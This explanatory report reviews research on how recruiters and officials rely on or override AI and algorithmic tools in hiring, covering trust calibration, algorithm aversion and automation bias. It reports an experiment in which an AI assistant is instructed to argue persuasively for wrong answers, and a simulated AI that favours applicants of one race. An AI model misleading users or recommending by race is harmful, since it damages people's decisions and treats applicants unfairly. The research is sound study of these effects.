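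For the experiment, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters, each with at least a year's experience, to review 44 applications for a software engineering job. They earned their usual hourly rate, plus up to $20 for accuracy. They had to pick applicants for interview on mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answer for every applicant, including those the recruiters rejected, which is something few employers ever know.

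Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work without a tool or with one of three tools. The instructions gave the tools' accuracy as about 75%, about 85% and more than 99%. Everyone judged four applications alone, then eight more with their tool if they had one. After each of these 12 decisions, they learned whether they were correct. The remaining 32 decisions counted towards the results, and recruiters received no feedback on them. The analysis left out 19 people who failed an attention check.

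The table adds the differences that Dell'Acqua estimated, after adjusting for recruiters' characteristics, to the averages of the group without a tool.

| | No tool | 75% tool | 85% tool | Perfect tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters' correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Correct decisions if the tool had decided alone | – | 75% | 85% | 100% |
| Decisions that followed the tool | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
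| Seconds spent on each application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Confidence-weighted score (1–10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |

Recruiters with the 75% tool were correct one percentage point more often than those with the 85% tool, but that gap could easily be due to chance (p = .52). The claim that the better tool led to worse judgement depends on the last row, where recruiters scored 10 for an extremely confident right answer, 1 for an extremely confident wrong one, and something in between for less confident answers. On this score, the p-value for the difference between the two tools was .06, or .05 after further adjustment for recruiters' experience and their accuracy on the first four applications. Researchers usually treat values below .05 as significant, so the result is borderline.

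The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the 75% tool spent about 50% longer on each application than those with no tool. But they did not open significantly more sections of the application than recruiters with the 85% tool, so they may have spent the extra time thinking, or deciding how to treat a doubtful recommendation.

One of the figures is hard to believe. Suppose the weaker tool was right 75% of the time, and recruiters followed it in 53% of decisions and were right in 75.4%. They must then have overridden about 24 of the tool's 25 mistakes in every 100 cases. People who were right 72% of the time on their own could hardly have been that good at spotting errors. Either the tool's accuracy was not quite 75% in these cases, or the paper used a stricter measure of following the tool than simple agreement.

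People using the perfect tool had read that it was right "more than 99%" of the time, and had seen it make no mistakes in eight practice rounds. They still overrode it about 15% of the time, and so were wrong about 15% of the time. Few can have misunderstood the accuracy figure, but many did not act on it.

### The number, the wording or the mistakes

The experiment became widely known through Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which says that recruiters with high-quality AI did worse than those with low-quality AI or none. Dell'Acqua's results don't support the comparison with no AI, since recruiters with the 85% tool were right slightly more often than those with no tool.

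Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, drew a different lesson from the same results. Recruiters with the 85% tool would have been right about 11 percentage points more often if they had accepted everything it recommended. Those with the 75% tool did no better than the tool alone. Collins concluded that employers should remove recruiters from simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them alert.

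That follows if the only aim is to predict a test score. But a recruiter filling a real job may also notice that an applicant has misread the advertisement, or weigh qualities that nobody has scored. Dell'Acqua told recruiters to consider only mathematical ability, so they had little chance to contribute anything the tool lacked. The results are therefore weak evidence about jobs where recruiters can contribute more.

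Collins also noticed that the instructions for the two imperfect tools differed in more than the percentage.

| 75% tool | 85% tool |
|---|---|
| had performed "well" | had performed "very well" |
| "pleased" with the candidates | "very pleased" with the candidates |
| "some mistakes" | "a few mistakes" |
| "large majority" correct | "vast majority" correct |
| "about 75%" | "about 85%" |

Any of these phrases could have made recruiters more or less careful. Collins suspected that the percentages had no effect but that some of the words might have. Fuzzy-trace theory would also predict this, because "a few mistakes" and "some mistakes" give readers different gists, while 85% and 75% both amount to "usually right". If Collins is correct, an employer could keep the better tool and make recruiters more careful just by describing it less favorably. He wanted a replication that combined the phrases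 and numbers differently, and expected the difference in time to be more likely to replicate than the difference in accuracy.

A third possible cause is that the recruiters saw their tools make mistakes, but eight practice rounds gave them little evidence of how accurate the tools were. If errors fell at random, 66% of recruiters with the 85% tool would have seen at most one mistake in practice, and so would 37% of those with the 75% tool. Many recruiters could not have told from practice which tool they had, so the instructions probably influenced their behaviour more. A researcher could test this by giving everyone the same description and varying only the number of mistakes in the practice rounds.

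### What people learn from a run of errors

Several recent experiments have varied the mistakes that people see. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from written instructions. Each participant saw one, three or five failures among the ten, then a summary of the results. Participants then bid to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

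The auction's rules made it best for people to bid what the chance was worth to them, so someone who expected the tool to succeed 90% of the time and didn't mind risk should have bid 45 cents.

| Failures in ten attempts | Bid that would match the record | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| 3 | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| 5 | 25 cents | 21 cents |

More failures lowered the bids by only 6 cents across the range, while the value of using the tool fell by 20 cents. Some of this caution may have been reasonable, because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their ability to do so. Such doubt would lower the bids and narrow the differences between them. Still, participants had both seen the failures and read the summary, and they bid more than three-quarters as much for a tool that failed half the time as for one that failed once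 in ten.

People can also be slow to adjust their beliefs to the evidence. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use an AI assistant for three kinds of task, with ten items each. The assistant was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. After each item, participants learned the correct answer and estimated the chance that the assistant would get the next one right.

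The researchers compared each change in belief with the change that Bayes' theorem requires:

change = (outcome − current belief) ÷ (S + t)

The outcome is 100 if the assistant was right and 0 if it was wrong, and t is the number of answers seen so far in that task. S measures how firmly someone held their starting belief, expressed as an equivalent number of earlier cases. If a person starts at 70% with S equal to 9 and the first answer is wrong, their estimate should drop by 70 ÷ 10, or 7 points. On average, participants moved only about half as far as the formula required, or 3 to 4 points in this example.

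Before each task, participants predicted what they would believe after one correct answer and after one wrong one, and S came from these predictions. They therefore reacted less to real outcomes than they had predicted. Careless predictions could explain some of the shortfall, because errors in S weaken the link between the required changes and the actual ones. But the result was much the same when the researchers replaced unusable predictions with fixed values of S.

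Beliefs about the assistant's accuracy also carried over from one task to the next. Someone whose belief was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next about 3 points higher, although the assistant's accuracy in one task did not predict its accuracy in another. Many employers use a single AI system for several tasks, so a recruiter who has seen it write good job advertisements may trust it more to score CVs, without having seen it score any.

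People who have used an adviser can still badly misjudge its accuracy. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an AI adviser was right 80% of the time when it made one of its two possible recommendations, but participants afterwards estimated only about 60% on average. Their estimates of its accuracy, overall and for each recommendation, were off by an average of 14 to 27 percentage points.

When a mistake occurs may also matter. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, showed 364 people 14 images that an AI system had sorted into harmful and harmless. Participants imagined themselves as military operators or as social media moderators. Most saw the system raise one false alarm, at the start, at the end or somewhere in between, and the rest saw no mistakes.

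On a five-point scale, average trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a serious false alarm came last, compared with 3.35 when a minor one came last. One participant said, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Every system that raised a false alarm had the same error rate, so a manager who read only the rate could not tell them apart.

The evidence on timing is weaker than the evidence on severity. The significant differences between pairs of groups all came from the military scenario, and all were between a serious late mistake and either minor mistakes or none. None was between a serious late mistake and a serious early one. Participants also rated their trust immediately after the final image, when a late mistake was fresh in their minds. They didn't have to make any decisions, so the results don't show whether an official whose vetting software raises an absurd alarm on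 Friday would check its flags differently on Monday.

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct comparison between being told about a tool and seeing how it performs. Each of 418 British adults received one of five introductions to an AI system that looks for skin cancer, and then saw one of five sets of 15 cases. How well their judgements matched the system's performance depended much more on the set of cases than on the introduction. A warning about the system's limits somewhat improved judgements of single cases. Participants got no better at judging the system as they worked through the cases, but they had little chance to, because nobody told them which of its predictions were correct.

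### Doubting an assistant and following it anyway

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether people need to be told the right answers. In their third experiment, 420 American students answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. They then received an AI assistant's advice on five of them. On the first four, the assistant argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. On the fifth, it always argued for the wrong answer to a question that the student had answered correctly and with great confidence.

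Half of the students talked with the assistant, and the others saw only a one-line hint. Only some students learned the correct answer after each question. The table shows how many gave up their correct answer on the last question.

| | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
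| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Students relied much more on an assistant with a good record when they received feedback, but the record made no significant difference when they didn't. A recruiting tool that shows only a score is closer to the one-line hint, which persuaded far fewer students than a conversation did. If an employer replaces the score with a chatbot that explains its recommendations, recruiters may therefore give up their own judgement more often, even if the recommendations are no better.

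Some people followed a bad adviser even after feedback had shown them its mistakes. In the first experiment, all the students received feedback, and some had just seen the assistant give four wrong answers out of four when they reached the last question, which was one they had been unsure about. Of these students, 61% adopted the assistant's answer, although they then rated their likelihood of following its advice in real life at an average of only 2.5 out of 7. When a question has only two answers, advice that is always wrong is as useful as advice that is always right, because people can choose the other answer.

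The second experiment gave no feedback. Students rated the assistant that had always been wrong as making more mistakes than the one that had always been right, but they adopted its answer almost as often (89% vs. 90%). Jones and colleagues suggest the students may have sensed that it was unreliable, but not strongly enough to act on it. This would be a failure of felt understanding. However, the students rated the assistant after the last conversation, so some may have begun to doubt it only after taking its advice.

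The students were also not paid for correct answers, and the assistant, unlike an ordinary hiring tool, was instructed to argue for falsehoods. The more general finding is that students relied heavily on the assistant from the start, before they had evidence that it was accurate, and became more careful mainly because of proven mistakes.

### Why personnel decisions supply poor feedback

Recruiters seldom get feedback like that. Hiring has all three of the problems that Jones and colleagues describe with feedback outside the laboratory: it may come late, depend on many things besides the advice, or never come.

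Suppose a manager hires ten people a year with a tool's help and reviews each of them after a year in the job. The manager needs three years to collect 20 results, and if 5% of the tool's recommendations are wrong, there is a 36% chance that none of those 20 results will show a mistake. The tool may have changed several times in the meantime. Participants in the experiments adjusted too little even though they saw each mistake seconds after the advice.

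When a result does arrive, it is hard to interpret. A new employee may fail because of a bad supervisor, an illness or a badly designed job. A manager who knows someone scored highly may give that person better assignments or a kinder review, which makes the tool look more accurate than it is.

Many results never arrive, because the employer doesn't see how rejected applicants would have performed.

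| Tool's advice | Manager's decision | What the manager finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Hire | Hire | Whether the tool was right |
| Hire | Reject | Nothing |
| Reject | Hire | Whether the manager was right to override it |
| Reject | Reject | Nothing |

A manager who always follows the tool will meet its false positives but none of its false negatives. If the vendor raised the cut-off so that the tool recommended fewer unsuitable people but turned away 100 suitable ones instead of 40, the manager would see only the drop in unsuitable recommendations.

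Managers who override the tool get equally one-sided feedback. They see how people they hired against its advice perform, but not how people they rejected against its advice would have performed. A manager can therefore turn down good candidates for years without seeing any evidence of the mistake.

A tool's mistakes are slightly easier to see in promotion, because people who are passed over usually stay with the employer. But they are still doing their old job, so their later work doesn't show how they would have done in the new one.

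In security vetting, even the people who pass may tell officials very little about a test's accuracy. Poor employees usually become noticeable within a year or two, but spies try to avoid notice, and most people who pass are harmless however good or bad the test is. If 10 of 10,000 employees were spies, an official who cleared 20 at random without testing them would have about a 98% chance of clearing no spies. Almost any tool would also appear to have a perfect record after clearing 20 people.

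## When managers give the tool too little weight

Individual managers get little feedback on their overrides, but a researcher with records from hundreds of managers can check whether those who often override a tool hire better or worse workers than those who rarely do. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, made this comparison across 15 firms.

### A traffic-light test

The firms were all hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Every firm gave new staff paid training, which could last from a week or two to a couple of months, yet half of the workers whose jobs had ended had left within 99 days. The firms bought an online test of skills, personality and fit for the job, which its maker advertised as a way to reduce turnover. Each applicant got a green, yellow or red result. The firms encouraged hiring managers to consider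 the colour but let them hire whomever they preferred.

Workers rated green stayed 12 days longer on average than those rated yellow, who stayed 18 days longer than those rated red. Locations adopted the test at different times, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare people hired with and without it in the same months. Workers hired with the test stayed just over 25% longer, or about 14% longer in an analysis limited to jobs that had ended.

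Managers still overrode the test often. For each applicant hired, the researchers counted one exception for every higher-scoring applicant passed over. Suppose five green, three yellow and two red applicants compete for three posts, and the manager hires two greens and a yellow. That makes three exceptions, because three greens were passed over for the yellow. The lowest-scoring choice, both reds and a yellow, would have made 19, so the manager's exception rate is 3 ÷ 19, or 16%. The average across nearly 3,700 groups of applicants was 22%.

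The managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation above average, the people hired stayed about 6% less time, even compared with those hired by other managers at the same location from similar applicants. A firm whose managers rarely made exceptions (the 10th percentile) would keep its workers an estimated 15% longer than one whose managers often did (the 90th percentile), or about two weeks longer on a stay of 100 days.

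### Mistakes or private knowledge

A manager may have had a good reason for any single exception, such as an impressive interview. Hoffman and colleagues could not see what managers knew, so they worked out what the overall pattern should look like if private knowledge were the only reason for exceptions. In their model, a manager values an applicant at

(1 − k) × a + k × b

where a is what the applicant is worth to the firm, b is anything else that attracts the manager, and k is the influence of b on the manager's choice. If k is 0, the manager overrides the test only when private information points to a better worker. Managers with more private information would then make more exceptions and hire better people. If k is large, managers make exceptions for reasons that do nothing for the firm, and frequent exceptions go with worse hires. The records showed the second pattern.

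The model combines favouritism and honest error in a single term, b. The data would look the same whether a manager knowingly favoured fellow football fans or sincerely believed that football fans make good clerks. So the study is evidence that managers gave the test too little weight, but it can't show how many of them misunderstood it.

The result could also have innocent explanations. The researchers saw hires but not job offers, so some "exceptions" may have been yellow applicants hired after every green one had said no. However, the result held in groups with at least as many green applicants as posts, where managers were less likely to run out of greens. The green applicants may also have been unusually weak in some months. To check this, the researchers looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than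 the yellows hired ahead of them, though this estimate was imprecise. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than reds hired as exceptions, and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. This comparison may make the test look slightly better than it is, because the applicants a manager later hired were probably the best of those passed over.

Managers who made more exceptions did not hire more productive people, which is evidence against another possible explanation, that they accepted shorter stays in return for better work. Six of the firms recorded output per hour for some of their workers, who made up about a quarter of all hires in the study.

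Managers in this study generally did not supervise the people they hired. That strengthens the inference, because a frequent overrider could not have driven new staff away by being a bad boss. It also limits how far the result applies, because a manager who will work with the new employee every day may be right to care about how well they get on. The workers in this study also each did a single task alone. Hoffman and colleagues cite later research that found managers' discretion over performance management valuable in a high-skilled service business. Their own results suggest that managers who often override the tool when hiring for jobs like those in the study should do so less, though some of their exceptions may have been right.

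### Losing faith after a mistake

Experiments can show more about why people set a good tool aside. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gave its name to people's tendency to prefer human judgement to an algorithm that predicts better.

In the first of five studies, 361 people played the part of business school admissions officers. They read details of real past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how successful each had been compared with classmates. A statistical model used the same details to make its own predictions. First, some participants made 15 practice forecasts and learned the right answers, some saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the right answers, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more applicants.

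The model predicted much better than the participants did. Across the studies that used this task, its predictions had a correlation of .53 with the applicants' real success, compared with .16 for the participants' predictions. In the first study, participants would have earned an average of $1.78 by choosing the model's forecasts and $1.38 by choosing their own. They rated their confidence in the model's forecasts and in their own from 1 to 5.

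| What participants had seen | Confidence in the model | Confidence in their own forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Only their own results | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| Only the model's results | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

People lost confidence in the model after seeing its mistakes, but seeing their own, larger mistakes did not significantly reduce their confidence in themselves. Participants who had seen the model perform were also less likely to bet on it. The 741 people across all five studies who saw both sets of forecasts were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 610 of them had seen it do better. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human.

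Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable. In another study, people ranked American states by their number of airline passengers. Those with no experience of the task expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got about 6. They also expected to get about 17 right themselves, but people got about 2. Although both did much worse than expected, people consistently lost confidence only in the model.

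The drop in use could be fairly small. Among participants in that study who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 63% bet on it if they had not seen it perform, and 55% did if they had. Even among those who had not seen it make any errors, more than a third bet against it.

People may still depart from a rule after being told how accurate it is. In a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, participants judged from report cards which students had won honours, with the help of a simple rule that was right 70% of the time. The researchers told some of them that most people can't beat 70% and that those who try do a lot worse. Most participants departed from the rule anyway and scored lower than if they had always followed it. They departed from it more when they received feedback after each case.

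### When people prefer the algorithm

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found the opposite tendency. In its first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. Everyone got the same advice, 163 pounds, one pound below the true figure. Some read that it came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged those guesses.

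People gave the advice an average weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people. Someone who first guessed 140 pounds would move to about 150 in the first case and 147 in the second. Similar differences appeared when people forecast the popularity of songs and guessed whom a stranger would find attractive. When the team asked other researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, those researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

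Even a weight of 0.45 may have been too low, because people should usually give about 0.5 to advice from one randomly chosen person, and this advice combined hundreds of guesses. So people can prefer an algorithm to other advisers and still give it too little weight compared with their own opinion.

The two sets of results conflict less than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the 2015 experiments who had not seen the model make mistakes chose it more often than they chose the human. Other researchers then cited the paper as proof of a general dislike of algorithms, though it had not claimed this. The effect that Logg and colleagues found also weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. It was weaker among national security professionals too, who relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did and were less accurate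 as a result. Earlier studies had found that in matters of taste, such as books and jokes, people preferred friends' recommendations to an algorithm's.

Later reviews try to explain why people resist algorithms in some cases and welcome them in others. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, list five causes of aversion, including a wish to stay in control, a belief that some experts know things no algorithm could, and a harsher reaction to an algorithm's errors than to a person's. Dietvorst's review, *Understanding When Laypeople Adopt Predictive Algorithms* (2025), treats both responses as real and looks for the conditions that produce each. In an interview with Chicago Booth, the business school where he works, he said people readily adopt algorithms for tasks like basic maths, where the right method always gives the right answer, but may abandon them where chance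 plays a large part.

Hiring has most of the features associated with aversion to predictive tools. Managers usually compare the tool with their own opinion rather than a stranger's, may have years of experience, and will meet some of the people it wrongly recommended. Job performance also depends heavily on chance.

### Exactly right or less wrong

Dietvorst attributes the role of chance to people's diminishing sensitivity to error. A small added error bothers them a lot when the forecast would otherwise be perfect, but hardly matters to them when the forecast is already bad.

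Imagine two forecasters who predict employees' performance ratings on a 100-point scale. One is steady and always misses by 4 points. The other is erratic, exactly right half the time and wrong by 10 points otherwise. The erratic forecaster's average error is 5 points, so the steady one is better by that measure. But suppose the displeasure someone feels at an error of e points is

displeasure = e^α

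The exponent α describes the person's attitude to large errors. If α is 1, each extra point of error bothers them equally. If it is above 1, each extra point bothers them more than the last, and if it is below 1, each bothers them less.

| α | Steady forecaster | Erratic forecaster | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4² = 16 | ½ × 10² = 50 | Steady |
| 1 | 4 | ½ × 10 = 5 | Steady |
| 0.5 | √4 = 2 | ½ × √10 = 1.6 | Erratic |

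Anyone whose α is below about 0.76 will prefer the erratic forecaster. Many statistical models minimise squared error, which corresponds to an α of 2, so they make cautious predictions that are rarely far off but may also rarely be exactly right. A manager with an α of 0.5 would find these predictions disappointing.

*People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) reports nine studies with 4,820 people. Participants were less likely to use the best possible algorithm when outcomes were harder to predict. They chose whichever method they thought more likely to give a near-perfect answer and, when other things were equal, preferred methods whose performance varied more. According to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, people chose their own forecasts more often as uncertainty rose, even when they recognised that the algorithm was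 better on average.

One of the 16 studies in Dietvorst (2025), *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, compared two versions of a model that had the same average error. About 500 people tried to predict the output of an imaginary machine from three numbers, and saw the model's prediction and the right answer after each of 20 attempts. For half of them, the model always missed by 1. For the rest, it was exactly right half the time and missed by 2 otherwise. Participants' own predictions missed by 1.77 on average, and only 11 people beat the model. Of those who saw the steady model, 36% let it determine their bonus, compared with 51% of those who saw the model that was sometimes exact. Both versions paid the same on average, and nearly everyone who rejected the model they saw could expect to earn less than if they had used it.

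In another experiment, however, 92% of people chose a model that always missed by 1 over one that was exact in two cases out of ten and missed by 4 or 8 in the rest. Most people would therefore accept some large errors for a good chance of an exact answer, but not if that chance was small and large errors were common.

In one of the more striking results, 87% of participants chose a model that was exact in six cases out of nine over one that minimised squared error, even though their bonus depended on squared error. The result is weaker than it looks, because the model they chose paid only about 6 cents less on a bonus of about a dollar. It also had the smaller average error (2.3 against 3.2), so participants may have preferred it because it was closer on average.

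### A misreading or a different goal

These choices could come from misunderstanding error or from wanting something other than the smallest average error. Dietvorst's evidence favours the second explanation. In one study, people saw 437 ratings of a phone charger and predicted the next one. The ratings averaged 3.9 stars, but the most common was 5. Most people predicted about 5, the answer with the best chance of being exactly right. People who scored higher on a short numeracy test were more likely to do this, from 54% of those with one right answer to 68% of those with all three, which is the opposite of what we would expect if confusion were the cause.

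The goal makes sense in a competition that rewards only the exact score, where an entrant should want the erratic forecaster. It makes less sense for an employer, because a new employee who performs 40 points below expectations usually does much more harm than one who performs 4 points below.

People can also misjudge how likely they or a model are to reach the goal. In the airline study, participants who had seen both sets of forecasts still expected about 16 exact answers from the model and 9 from themselves, far more than either could achieve. A manager who rejects a selection test because it is never exactly right, and relies on an interview instead, is choosing another imprecise forecast that is often worse. In a study described by Chicago Booth, people kept to human forecasts even though they believed the algorithm would do better, because it did not usually meet their performance goal.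 It would have been more useful to compare the algorithm with the human forecasts than with that goal.

Diminishing sensitivity can't fully explain algorithm aversion. Participants who were asked in the 2015 studies thought the model was more likely than a person to make a perfect forecast. Under Dietvorst and Bharti's theory, they should have chosen the model, but many did not. The theory also applies best to tools that predict a number. When a tool outputs only "hire" or "reject", its answer is either right or wrong, so managers have no near misses to prefer.

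### Faith in reading people

Some reasons for overriding a tool are particularly strong in personnel work. In 2008 the psychologist Scott Highhouse argued that employers keep relying on intuition because they believe that job performance can be predicted almost perfectly and that experience makes people better at predicting it. Someone who holds the first belief will see a published error rate as a sign that the test is defective, but will have no such figure to hold against an interview. The second belief is doubtful in jobs where people learn the results of their decisions late or never.

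Participants in the 2015 experiments similarly rated people as better than the model at learning from mistakes, improving with practice and finding underappreciated candidates. They also said, correctly, that the model was better at weighing information consistently. This is one of the main reasons statistical models predict well, but knowing it did not persuade participants to use the model.

Interviews can make people confident in their judgments without giving them useful information. Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) asked students to predict other students' grades from their past grades and, in some cases, from an interview as well. Some interviewees secretly answered questions at random. Interviewers were as confident in impressions based on random answers as in those based on real ones, and interviews made their predictions worse. Given the choice, people said they would prefer a random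 interview to none. This fits the illusion of validity that Kahneman noticed among army assessors. An employer can tell whether such confidence is justified only by comparing results, as Hoffman and colleagues did.

The wish for autonomy is harder to answer with evidence. A manager may accept that the tool predicts better and still not want the job of signing off its decisions. Participants in the 2015 experiments were more willing to bet on the model over another person's forecasts than over their own, although this compares separate studies. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* found that people use an imperfect algorithm more if they can adjust its forecasts even slightly, and that they care little about how large the adjustment can be. This suggests that they don't want control only to correct errors, since a larger adjustment would let them correct larger errors.

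An employer could try to tell the two motives apart by showing managers how their past overrides had turned out. Managers who had overestimated their skill should then override the tool less, if they believed the figures, while those who mainly wanted a say would probably keep overriding it or find other ways to influence decisions.

### What overriding costs today

Hoffman and colleagues studied a questionnaire-based test with three possible results. Many employers now use AI to assess recorded interviews, a task only people used to do. If such tools now assess candidates more accurately than recruiters do, overriding them harms hiring decisions more than it used to.

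Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, tested this with real applicants for American jobs as programmers, web designers and content creators. About 1,000 applicants answered five standard interview questions. A commercial AI tool scored the transcripts, and four professional recruiters scored the recordings by the same criteria. About a year later, the researchers looked for the applicants on LinkedIn and found about 80% of them.

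The table shows how much each outcome rose, in percentage points, with a score one standard deviation higher.

| Outcome a year later | AI score | Recruiters' score |
|---|---|---|
| Had a new job or role | 7.2 | 3.9 |
| Had found work (people unemployed when they applied) | 7.9 | 1.2 |
| Held a senior job title | 6.1 | −1.2 |

When the researchers used both scores together to predict who would have a new job or role, the AI score kept almost all of its predictive value, while the recruiters' score lost most of its value. Once the AI score was known, a recruiter's disagreement with it was very little help in predicting who would find a new job.

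The recruiters' scores may have been less informative because first impressions carried over to later questions. Their scores for the first question correlated above .80 with their scores for each later question, compared with about .5 for the AI. The recruiters also bunched their scores in the middle of the scale, and the scores they gave later in the day were less predictive.

These results allow a rough estimate of how overriding the AI would affect an employer's shortlist. About 44% of applicants had a new job or role after a year. Suppose an employer shortlists a quarter of its applicants. If scores follow the bell curve, the top quarter score about 1.27 standard deviations above average. About 53% of the people on the AI's shortlist would then have a new job or role a year later, compared with about 49% of those on the recruiters' list. Letting recruiters replace the AI's ranking completely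 would therefore mean about 4 fewer successful people in every 100 shortlisted. The difference would probably be smaller if recruiters changed only some of the AI's choices.

That is a real but modest loss, and the AI score was a weak predictor. It explained only about 2% of the variation in who got a new job or role, a correlation of about .14. In a direct test, the difference between how well the AI and the recruiters predicted this outcome was only borderline significant. The difference was clearer for seniority, but some applicants probably held senior jobs before they applied.

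A more basic problem is that finding a job doesn't show that someone does it well. The company that supplied the AI runs an interview platform used by more than 60% of the Fortune 100, a list of America's largest companies. Some applicants may have found work because other employers' software gave high scores to the same kinds of answers. The AI score would then predict success in the job market even if it were unrelated to performance at work.

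The recruiters in this study never saw the AI's scores, so they could not override them. If they had seen them, they might have corrected some of the AI's mistakes or added their own. Their choices would also have changed who got through. Men made up 59% of all applicants, 63% of the recruiters' top tenth and 42% of the AI's. An employer would need to know which top tenth performed better at work before deciding which selection was biased.

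The tool used RoBERTa, a language model released in 2019, and was trained on more than 125,000 interviews that human experts had rated. Newer systems may extract more from an interview, so managers who ignored them would lose more useful information.

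## When decision-makers follow the tool too readily

Managers who override a useful test can lose good workers. They can also make the opposite mistake of accepting a tool's output without enough checking, which psychologists call automation bias. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of drivers whose blind trust in satellite navigation has led them into dangerous or comical situations.

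Automation bias produces two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they act on wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss something because the tool didn't flag it. In the National Research Council's imaginary workforce, 39 loyal employees fail the polygraph at the "friendly" threshold and 8 spies pass. An official who withheld clearance from everyone who failed would make 39 errors of commission. An official who investigated only those who failed would make 8 errors of omission, and might never discover them because nothing would draw attention to the spies who passed.

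Automation bias means skipping a check that would have been worth making, so following wrong advice is not always a sign of it. If a tool is right 90% of the time and its user could not do better in the time available, accepting its answers is sensible even though one in ten will be wrong.

Heavy workloads make it tempting to skip checks. Suppose a recruiter has eight hours to read 200 applications, or 2.4 minutes for each. If a tool flags 20 as suspicious and the recruiter spends ten minutes on each, that leaves about a minute and a half for each of the other 180, the ones where errors of omission can occur. People may also pay less attention when they think a tool is good. Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent less time on each application with the 85% tool than with the 75% one.

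Checks can also fail because recruiters and vendors each rely on the other to catch what they miss. Suppose a tool catches 90 of 100 fake applicants, and a recruiter who read the other ten applications carefully would catch seven more. A recruiter who assumes the tool has already dealt with the problem may skim those ten and catch only two, so eight fakes get through instead of three. The vendor may also have settled for a weaker tool because it expected recruiters to check the results.

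People may also feel less responsible for a decision that a tool recommended. Gaudeul and colleagues cite research by Ghasemaghaei and Kordzadeh, who found that decision-makers do not necessarily feel guilty about following a biased algorithm. Ghasemaghaei and Kordzadeh compare this to obedience to authority, in which people shift responsibility for an act to whoever told them to do it.

### Choosing interviewees with a biased assistant

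Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how far people follow an AI that favours applicants of one race. They analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 people. The participants were American adults from Prolific, a website for paid online studies, rather than professional recruiters. The largest group, 39%, said they had a little experience of hiring or managing people.

In each of four rounds, participants read a job description, had four minutes to read the CVs of five men, and chose three to interview. Of the experiment's 16 jobs, eight, such as nurse practitioner, paid more than $110,000 a year, and eight, such as housekeeper, paid less than $35,000. Two of the applicants were white, and another two were either both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. Participants could tell this from the applicants' names and the associations they belonged to. The researchers used ChatGPT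 to write the CVs, and for each job picked four that a separate group of people had rated about equally good. The fifth applicant was unqualified.

The first round had no AI. In the others, a green tick or a red cross showed whether a simulated AI recommended each applicant. A neutral AI recommended one white and one non-white applicant. A severely biased AI recommended both applicants from one group and neither from the other. A moderately biased AI favoured one group about three-quarters of the time. The researchers took that rate from tests of three real language models, which mostly favoured white applicants, and reversed the preference to create an AI with the opposite bias.

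Participants who chose three of the four qualified applicants had to take two from one group and one from the other. The table gives the researchers' estimates of how often white applicants got two of the three places.

| AI's recommendations | Well-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favoured white applicants | 75% | 70% |
| Severely favoured white applicants | 90% | 85% |
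| Moderately favoured non-white applicants | 25% | 23% |
| Severely favoured non-white applicants | 9% | 14% |

Participants treated the two groups about equally when they had no AI or a neutral one. With a moderately biased AI, they favoured each group about as often as the AI did, although three of the eight comparisons between moderate bias and the unbiased rounds were not statistically significant. With a severely biased AI, their decisions were slightly less biased than its recommendations.

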